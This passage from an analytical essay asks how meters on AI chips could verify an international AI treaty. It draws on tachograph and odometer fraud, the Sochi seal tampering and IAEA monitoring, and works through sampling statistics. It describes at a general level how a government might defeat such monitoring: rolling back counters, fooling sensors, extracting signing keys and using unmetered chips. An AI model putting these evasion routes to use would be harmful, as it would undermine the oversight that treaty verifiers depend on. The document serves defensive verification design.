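Russia and Belarus did lose their supply of cards, for a different reason. After the EU imposed sanctions over the war in Ukraine, European companies that supplied the cards and their chips suspended business with both countries. The two governments said they could hardly provide their drivers with cards any more, and proposed amending the agreement to let a country declare "force majeure" (circumstances beyond its control) and stop requiring digital tachographs on its vehicles' international journeys. *Council Decision (EU) 2023/983*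 (2023) instructed member states to oppose the amendment, because nobody would have assessed the country's claim and the loophole would probably have defeated the agreement's purpose.

Cutting a state off also deprives the verifier of information, because drivers without cards leave no card record that a foreign inspector can read. If a verifier punished another state by revoking its chips' keys, it would lose its readings from those chips.

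The excluded state can also build its own system. Reform.news' *Belarus and Russia Working on an Alternative to the European System* reports that the two countries were developing a technical equivalent. A Belarusian transport official said its main advantage was its independence from other systems that use digital signatures. That independence would also be its main weakness for a foreign inspector, who would have to trust signatures that no authority outside the two countries had checked.

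Belarus has also used its control of its territory against foreign trucks. According to a European Commission paper published by the Council of the EU, Belarus prevented about 1,000 Lithuanian-registered trucks from returning to the EU after a border closure in autumn 2025. It charged €120 a day to park each truck, and owners who didn't pay risked confiscation. Within the AETR's forum, the Commission proposed sending a letter and adding an item to a meeting's agenda. The EU took a stronger measure outside the agreement when it extended its sanctions on Belarus in December 2025. An AI agreement would probably also depend on outside pressure.

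### Sochi: a government opens the seals in secret

The best-documented case of a government defeating tamper-evident seals comes from sport. When an athlete gives a urine sample, officials divide it between two glass bottles, A and B, designed so that removing the caps causes visible damage. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who investigated Russian doping for the World Anti-Doping Agency, reported in 2016 that Russia's security service, the FSB, had learned to remove the caps and put them back without damage visible to the naked eye.

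At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, laboratory staff passed bottles of athletes' urine at night through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. FSB officers took the bottles to a neighbouring building and opened them. Staff then replaced the contents with clean urine that the athletes had given months earlier, adjusted, for instance with salt, to match the values on the original forms. The laboratory's international accreditation and the foreign experts working there during the Games did not prevent this, because the host government controlled the neighbouring building.

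The scheme came to light because Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run the laboratory, left Russia and described the operation to the New York Times in May 2016. McLaren's experts then knew what to look for, and they found scratches on the inside of bottle caps. Some samples contained more salt than a human body can produce, and two from female ice hockey players contained male DNA. The experts could run these tests because the bottles were by then in Switzerland, out of the Russian government's reach.

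The seals did keep evidence of tampering, but nobody found it for two years. Inspectors can detect tampering only if they use the right test. The athletes' appeals also showed that a mark on a cap proves little by itself. In February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport found the evidence insufficient against 28 of the 39 athletes whose cases it decided. This would be less of a problem for chips, because an agreement could hold the state responsible for any broken seal without anyone having to prove who opened it.

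Making a better bottle was also difficult. The manufacturer introduced a new model after the scandal, but in January 2018 a laboratory in Cologne warned that it might be possible to open some of the new bottles by hand after freezing them.

### North Korea and Iran: a government removes the meter

In December 2002 North Korea openly ended IAEA monitoring of its nuclear plants at Yongbyon. It had frozen the plants under a 1994 agreement with the United States, and the IAEA kept seals and cameras there, including on a store of about 8,000 used fuel rods. The agreement was collapsing over American accusations that North Korea had a secret programme to enrich uranium. That month North Korea told the IAEA that it would restart the plants, removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It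 later said it had extracted the plutonium from the rods, and it tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

The seals at Yongbyon worked, because the IAEA knew as soon as North Korea broke them that it could no longer account for the fuel rods. Other governments then had almost four years to prevent the country's first nuclear test, but they failed. The seals also could not detect uranium enrichment elsewhere, just as a meter on a declared chip cannot detect an undeclared one.

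Iran restricted monitoring in stages. The 2015 nuclear deal had let the IAEA monitor more than its usual agreements allow. From February 2021 Iran let the additional cameras run but kept the recordings. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board had criticised it for not explaining traces of uranium at undeclared sites, Iran had 27 cameras removed. It left about 40 that its basic agreement with the agency required. The IAEA later reported that it had lost its "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and could not restore it.

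With chips, a verifier could at least set an upper limit on what it had missed. If inspectors know that a thousand chips were out of sight for 30 days, the chips can't have run for more than 720,000 chip-hours. By contrast, nobody can calculate from outside how many centrifuges a workshop made while the cameras were off.

A government that secretly falsifies its records wants to keep the benefits of the agreement, including the other side's restraint, while one that openly refuses to comply has decided it can do without them. A better meter makes falsification harder, so it may lead some governments to refuse openly instead. Open refusal is still better for the other states than secret cheating, because they learn that the agreement has failed and can stop restraining themselves, but knowing this doesn't prevent what the refusing state does next.

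A government can also break the rules and blame an accident, as truck drivers did when they destroyed their cards and blamed static electricity. If 1% of meters failed by accident on each journey, about ten in a shipment of a thousand would arrive broken, and a few deliberate failures among them would be hard to spot. The force majeure clause would have given a whole country a similar excuse, because Russia or Belarus could have cited a real shortage of cards and nobody could have checked how severe it was.

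### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident?

Engineers had this argument about smart cards in the 1990s. According to Anderson, the pay-TV companies believed that chips could eventually resist any practical attack, while Visa and Intel assumed that every device would fail and wanted systems that could detect attacks and recover from them. The British broadcaster BSkyB had to replace all its cards about once a year. Its card technology supplier had increased its research staff from 60 to 200 in four years, but the pirates still kept up.

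He wrote that by 1998 most engineers agreed that tamper resistance was useful but that designers should plan for it to fail. New American postage meters, for example, combined a well-protected processor with a signed barcode on every letter, which the post office could scan in transit to find fraud. Replacing a smart card cost about 10 ECU, but a meter inside an AI chip would be far harder to replace every year, so detecting attacks would matter even more than it did for pay-TV.

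The same two positions have reappeared in the debate about AI chips. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 version of the memo that forecast prototypes by the end of 2025, takes the stricter one. It requires that even highly sophisticated physical tampering cannot bypass the device's checks without making the chip permanently unusable.

The main argument for this standard is that punishment may come too late. North Korea needed years to get from broken seals to a nuclear test, but a thousand diverted chips could finish a training run during a ten-day journey, and the government could copy the resulting file before inspectors saw the first broken seal. A tamper-proof chip would also be the only kind that could still constrain a state that openly refused to comply, since opening the chip would destroy it. The memo argues that because the chip would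 enforce the rules itself, states could do without central registries and foreign inspectors, an arrangement some governments would find easier to accept.

Nobody has shown that such a chip is possible. Ansari reports that even the engineers behind one of the leading designs expect early versions to compromise on security. The protection must also work without mains electricity, and the memo's suggestions include supplying power during shipping and destroying the chip if its power runs out. The second could let a flat battery ruin a legitimate shipment, which would be worth $30 million if it held a thousand chips at $30,000 each.

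Governments may also refuse such chips for political reasons. A few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, would control chips that enforce rules or shut down remotely. The IAEA has no comparable power, as it works with the consent of its members and can't switch off a reactor. Some designers have proposed requiring a majority of several governments to approve certain training runs, but no detailed design exists.

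Ansari therefore argues for two levels of protection. Tampering by companies and criminal groups only has to cost more than complying, while tampering by governments has to leave evidence that inspectors can later find by examining chips, cutting some of them open, or comparing them with a registry. Making tampering detectable is a much easier engineering task than preventing it, and inspectors don't need to examine every chip.

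The table shows how well this would work if inspectors took chips at random from a shipment of a thousand and examined them in a laboratory.

| Chips altered | Chips examined | Chance of finding at least one, if the laboratory recognises every alteration | If it recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 88% | 64% |
| 16 | 20 | 28% | 15% |
| 16 | 134 | 90% | 68% |

Sampling works well against a government that alters many chips, but badly against one that alters only the sixteen it needs to pass the lower threshold. Examining 134 chips would solve that problem, but would use up more than an eighth of the shipment if the examination destroys them. The last column matters because the experts in the Sochi case recognised the marks only after an insider had told them about the method. Inspectors also have to get the chips to a laboratory that the prover doesn't control.

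Some proposals rely less on the chip. Harack and colleagues assume that every tool has weaknesses, so they combine several. One of their schemes uses verification hardware in each data centre, together with a separate data centre that both sides have checked. They think states could verify rules for data centres in this way within a few years if they made a serious effort. But that hardware stays in the building when the chips leave, so in transit the verifier has only the chips, their packaging and whatever travels with them.

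When the cheat is a state, tamper evidence is the more realistic standard, because a government could secretly defeat even a very good lock and the verifier would want to find out. Tamper evidence is enough only if the other governments can tolerate one completed training run and would respond to a broken seal. If a single run could do irreparable harm, the memo's case for prevention is stronger, however hard the engineering. But prevention also needs the consent of the government it would restrain, and a government that might later want to leave the agreement has good reason to refuse chips that would stop working if it left.

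## Which lessons carry over to a meter on an AI chip?

Some tachograph and odometer frauds would threaten any meter, because they exploit a structure that all usage records share. Others depended on gearboxes, tired drivers or garages, which chips don't have. Looking at the five links of a record, from the sensor to the person who reads the result, helps to tell the two kinds of fraud apart.

### The sensor

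A strong magnet on a tachograph's motion sensor made a moving truck appear stationary in the correctly encrypted record that inspectors saw. Encryption and signatures protect a measurement only after the sensor has produced it. If a chip's meter missed a week of computing, it would still produce a validly signed record of zero use for that week. This lesson applies fully to chips, because a signature on any device can only show who signed a record and whether it has changed since.

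Trucks are a poor guide to how often people would fool a chip's meter. A tachograph's sensor is on the outside of a gearbox, where a driver can reach it with a magnet. A chip's meter would lie among billions of transistors, and fooling it would probably take a laboratory or a flaw in the design. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a larger, more complex chip makes it harder for an attacker to find the right spot, but also harder for a defender to find a hidden alteration.

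Zero is also the easiest false reading to produce. A tachograph showed the same speed whether the truck was parked, a fuse had blown or the sensor had been unscrewed. Similarly, a chip meter that has stopped counting looks like the meter of a chip that hasn't run. An inspector can detect a stopped meter by running a calculation of known size on the chip at departure and on arrival, and checking that the count rises by the right amount. Workshops test tachographs in much the same way, by driving the truck over a measured kilometre. Passing both chip tests shows that the meter worked on those two days, but it could have stopped counting in between.

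### A second source that fails for its own reasons

Europe responded to magnet tampering by adding a second source of motion data, which helps only if one action can't defeat both sources. The driver card and the vehicle unit always agreed, even when the sensor was wrong, because both took their figures from it.

A chip that reports its own location fails this test. Servers at known places would send the chip a message and time its signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second puts the chip within 150 km of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years. But if the chip signs its location and its usage count with the same secret key, anyone who extracts the key can falsify both. A chip without power also can't reply.

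*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chip, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as electricity use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence services. The taps and sensors are meant for data centres, but a simple electrical sensor could also travel with a server. A sealed logger over each server's power inlet would only have to detect whether current was flowing, which would avoid the difficulty of converting watts into operations.

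| Second source in transit | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seal on the container | Someone opened it | Inspectors must recognise a skilled opening |
| Tracker on the container | A detour or an unexplained stop | The container can travel on without the chips |
| Logger on the power inlet | Current reached the server | Chips could run in another server |
| Electricity use elsewhere | A large new consumer | Small sites don't stand out |

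The sources have different weaknesses, so it helps to combine them. A seal makes the tracker and the logger far more useful, because someone has to open the container to remove the chips or move them to another server. Electricity use is the weakest check. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-class chips with a 10-megawatt site, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect. A thousand diverted chips would need about one megawatt, and sixteen would need 16 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply.

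Suppose a government has a 20% chance of getting an altered meter past the inspectors and a 20% chance of getting an opened seal past them. If the two checks are independent, it has a 4% chance of succeeding at both. If the same bribed inspector signs off the meter and the seal, the chance could stay close to 20%. The principle of using independent checks applies fully to chips, but independence is harder to achieve because the shipping firm and the grid operator may both answer to the government that owns the chips, whereas a toll company doesn't work for the truck driver.

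### The path between the parts

Encrypting the signal in the tachograph's cable led fraudsters to target the sensor instead. Designers of chip enclosures try to leave no cable exposed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a single enclosure that holds the AI chip, its memory and the processor that monitors it, and that wipes the signing key if anyone tampers with the enclosure. The tamper detector works separately from the monitoring processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

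If cheats behave as they have with trucks, they would then attack whatever is just outside the enclosure or try to rebuild the device from genuine parts. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in data centres, so large-scale disassembly of this kind of hardware is realistic. They suggest that components compare identifiers and not work in unfamiliar combinations. The tachograph's vehicle unit checks its sensor in a similar way, but if the check fails, it only logs a warning and keeps running.

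This inference is weaker than the one about signatures. Truck fraud moved from one part of the recording chain to the next because each new method was cheap. On a sealed chip, the next method may cost a hundred times as much, so few cheaters may use it.

### The store and the right to reset it

Anyone who can write to an odometer's memory can replace the total. The tachograph limited that power to workshops, which then became a route for fraud. On a chip, anyone allowed to reset the meter, install new firmware (the software built into the device) or open the enclosure for repairs has the same kind of access as a tachograph workshop.

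Chips need much less of this access than trucks. Tyres wear and gearboxes break, so someone has to recalibrate a tachograph, but a counter of hours or operations has nothing to calibrate. Designers could leave out the reset, because the verifier only needs the difference between two readings. For rare events, O'Gara and colleagues describe a counter that irreversibly burns one microscopic fuse per event, which they think suits only small totals. It would be a good way to record how often a chip is started up during a journey, since the permitted number is zero.

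Repairs are harder to avoid. An enclosure that keeps out cheats also keeps out technicians, so a faulty chip must either be scrapped or opened in front of an inspector. Firmware updates pose a similar problem. They are needed to fix flaws in the meter's software, but anyone who can issue them can also change what the meter counts. Vehicles offer a strong lesson here, because every generation of the tachograph has had bribed fitters and dishonest workshops. A treaty can't eliminate maintenance access, but it can limit it to very few people.

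### Identity, and chips without a meter

Drivers borrowed cards or obtained duplicates because the tachograph could not check who had inserted a card. An AI chip has no driver to identify, and if each chip generates its own key and the verifier holds a copy of the registry, most of these frauds have no equivalent.

Ghosting has a counterpart in AI chip use. The charts from Dundee and Southampton recorded the trucks correctly but concealed who had driven them. A government could similarly show clean meter records for its declared chips while doing the forbidden computing on chips that have no meter, which a better meter would not prevent.

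Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The number of chips without meters grows with every month of delay.

Old tachographs stayed on the road beside new ones for years. Chips age faster, and O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of about three years. But Ansari stresses that the computing needed to reach a given AI capability keeps falling, so an old chip may remain useful to a cheat long after a data centre would have replaced it. Replacing the old stock at once would be expensive, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the cost for 4 million chips at $120 billion.

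Fitting meters to existing chips would be quicker. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to two years to develop a secure processor and enclosure that can be added to a chip, and about another year to produce and fit them. Installers would need physical access to every chip, so someone would have to find the chips first. Installation would also create a role like that of tachograph workshops, because thousands of technicians would be fitting meters on the premises of the party being measured.

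The problem of old chips without meters carries over almost unchanged, since it doesn't depend on how anyone cheats. It matters less for a single journey, because unmetered chips elsewhere don't weaken the evidence about the thousand chips in the crates, and the parties could agree that only metered chips may travel without an inspector.

### Reading a broken meter

Drivers destroyed their cards because the rules then let them drive for 15 days without one. Any fallback for broken chip meters would invite the same abuse. Counting a broken meter as ten days of use would remove the reward for breaking it. The draft treaty's thresholds determine how many broken meters that rule can handle.

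On the draft's assumptions, one H100 performs about 8.6 × 10²⁰ operations in ten days. Eleven chips would stay just under the lower threshold of 10²², and twelve would exceed it. In a shipment of a thousand, inspectors could therefore accept a failure rate of 1.1% without investigating further. They would have to keep a running total of failed meters across shipments, because a training run can stop and resume. Ten shipments with eleven failed meters each would allow 9.5 × 10²² unrecorded operations.

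The rule gives an honest government a reason to want reliable meters, but it also penalizes that government for bad ones. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms add up across thousands of chips. No such meter exists yet, so its failure rate is unknown. About 1% of driver cards fail each year because of static electricity, and a similar failure rate per journey would use up nearly the whole allowance.

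Officers who checked trucks also left much of their evidence unread. This should be easier to avoid with chips, because a journey needs only two readings per chip and a computer can compare them.

### What makes chips harder

Vehicle regulators can succeed without catching everyone. If a register cuts rollback from 7% of sales to 1%, most buyers are better off. But an AI treaty could fail because of one missed shipment of chips. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments might spend billions of dollars on evading verification, and they want verification to make violations several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. The largest improvement claimed for any vehicle measure is the fall under Car-Pass from 60,000 cases a year to 1,466, a factor of about 40. Fraud rates don't measure how hard a violation is, but the comparison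 gives an idea of how demanding the target is.

Chip meters also have almost no history of use against real cheats. Each new tachograph countered frauds that police had already found on the road, but a chip meter's first serious opponent might be a government that defeats it and never reveals how. Related products have not done well under attack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024 alone. Security specialists consulted for the paper said that chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Ansari adds that the H100's protections were designed for customers who share a cloud service, and don't stop an owner from physically attacking the chip.

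Secrecy is another obstacle. Europe requires tachographs to delete most position data to protect drivers' privacy, which leaves inspectors with less evidence. Governments and AI companies have far more sensitive information to protect than a truck's route. O'Gara and colleagues fear that leaks through a monitoring device, or even the suspicion of leaks, could intensify the race between rivals. They cite the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which would have given American agencies access to encrypted phone calls. It never came into wide use, partly because people objected to the surveillance.

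### What makes chips easier

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten count three producers of the necessary memory and one supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC manufactures almost all the processors. Concentration alone doesn't prevent fraud, since two companies supply practically all of Europe's tachographs and fraud still happens. But a chip factory can build the meter into the chip, whereas a workshop attaches a tachograph to a gearbox that someone else made. The factory can also make the first entry in the register, so a chip would have no earlier use to hide, unlike a car, which gets a clean history if its odometer is rolled back before the first recorded reading.

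Each chip is also worth far more than the equipment that would guard it. If $20,000 could pay for two inspectors to accompany a $30 million shipment for ten days, they would add less than 0.1% to its cost, whereas no transport ministry could put an inspector in every truck cab.

It also helps that the owner claims the chips did nothing in transit. They can travel unpowered in sealed containers, and if the parties forbid anyone to start them before the arrival reading, any increase in the count is a violation. The meter reveals no secrets about permitted work, because no work is permitted in transit. Under a related provision in the draft treaty, the owner must switch hardware off where other checks can't provide assurance, and the verifier continuously confirms that it stays off.

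*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes tamper-evident enclosures as useful where inspectors can examine the chips and misuse need not be prevented immediately. It says the seals and round-the-clock cameras used for nuclear materials should be fairly simple to adapt. These methods suit a sealed shipping container better than a working server, which gives off a lot of heat and must be accessible to technicians. Even for a container, they are useful only if misuse need not be prevented immediately, since inspectors examine the chips only after the journey.

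### Why two equal readings are not enough

Suppose a chip's meter shows 5,000 hours both at departure and on arrival. The chip may have stayed in its crate, or it may have run for 200 hours before someone rolled the count back from 5,200 to 5,000. As with an odometer, a rollback can hide only the use since the last true reading, which on a ten-day journey is at most 240 hours per chip.

This limit is far too loose to settle the question. A thousand chips would pass the draft's lower threshold in about 2.8 hours, so a verifier who relied on readings alone would need them at least that often. A tracker can tighten the limit a little. If it shows that the container was moving for six of the ten days, and nobody can run the chips on the move, the remaining four days are still enough for about 3.4 × 10²³ operations, 34 times the threshold.

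The readings are still useful. Because the verifier keeps the departure reading, a government can't use the journey to erase computing that an earlier reading already captured. To hide new computing, it has to tamper with the meter on every chip it uses, by stopping the count or lowering it afterwards. Either kind of tampering may leave traces in the hardware, so the verifier has to examine some of the chips themselves.

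### How many chips to examine

Let f be the share of chips that someone has misused and d the chance that an examination recognises a misused chip. A check on a randomly chosen chip then exposes misuse with probability f × d. If the verifier examines n chips, the chance of exposing at least one is

1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ.

Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and misused 1,000 of them, or 1%. The table shows the result of examining 300 chips and the number that must be examined for a 95% chance of detecting misuse. The middle row uses a detection rate of 42%, the share of proven odometer frauds that the American vehicle database had flagged. Few other detection rates have been measured in the vehicle precedents.

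| Chance that an examination recognises misuse (d) | Chance of finding at least one in 300 | Examinations needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 42% | 72% | 712 |
| 20% | 45% | 1,497 |

If each examination destroys a $30,000 chip, 300 checks cost $9 million and 1,497 cost about $45 million. Inspectors who examine 300 chips and find no misuse can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of chips were misused, if the test always works. If the test recognises one misused chip in five, they can rule out only misuse rates above about 5%, which is 5,000 chips in this country.

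The formula assumes that each examination succeeds or fails independently. At Sochi, however, the laboratories missed all the opened bottles until an insider explained the method. Suppose the 20% is instead the chance that the inspectors know the government's method at all. Examining 300 chips then gives about a 19% chance of finding misuse, and examining every chip in the country raises it only to 20%. Money for better tests, or for whistleblowers who can reveal the method, would then achieve more than money for larger samples.

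Innocent anomalies also limit how far inspectors can trust a suspicious result. If an examination wrongly flags one honest chip in a thousand, 300 checks of honest chips have a 26% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. The American agency rejected more than half of the apparent odometer rollbacks in its sample. Chip inspectors would need to agree on a second test for suspicious results before making their first accusation.

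Random selection would also let the verifier estimate how common misuse is, within the limits of the test. Truck inspectors lack such an estimate.

### A pessimistic and an optimistic reading

Pessimists can point out that people have falsified the meters they hold for as long as such meters have existed. Tachographs have been compulsory in new European trucks for decades. They now have certified hardware, signed records and a second source of motion data, yet German police still found a concealed switch in an almost new truck. If a haulier with a few thousand euros to gain can manage that, a government with its own laboratories can surely defeat a chip meter.

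Vehicle fraud is a good reason not to rely on the meter alone. But truck drivers have their vehicles to themselves nearly all year, and authorities examine fewer than 5% of the days they work. A government that diverts a shipment of chips has to tamper with every chip it uses, reseal the container and deliver the chips to inspectors waiting to examine them. Much of the vehicle fraud also took no technical skill. It exploited lenient rules for broken cards, unsupervised fitters and offices that didn't compare their files. The drafters of a treaty can close those gaps before the first shipment. This argument doesn't cover a government that altered its chips years earlier or planted a flaw at the factory.

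One reason for optimism is that registers and paperwork can reduce odometer fraud. In Belgium, detected fraud fell to a fraction of a percent of sales. In the United States, the share of one leasing company's cars with rolled-back odometers fell from about 50% to 4% after sellers had to state the mileage on the title. Neither country needed a better odometer, because the evidence came from records that sellers found hard to change. A register of AI chips could begin at the factory, and it would cover fewer and more valuable items than a car register does. Protective hardware can also improve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that breaking the iPhone's software lock was common in the early to mid-2010s, while publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone several years without an update.

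Registers worked for cars because a seller who can hide only a few thousand kilometres gains very little, but ten hidden days of computing could be worth a great deal. The Belgian readings also come from thousands of garages with no stake in the sale, while no independent observer sees the chips between departure and arrival unless the parties appoint one. Even the American result would be poor by the standards of a treaty. If 4% of a thousand chips escaped detection, those forty could pass the lower threshold in about three days. The iPhone improved over years in which outsiders attacked it openly and Apple could respond with updates. A chip meter would need the same public testing before a treaty depended on it, and that can't begin until someone builds a working prototype.
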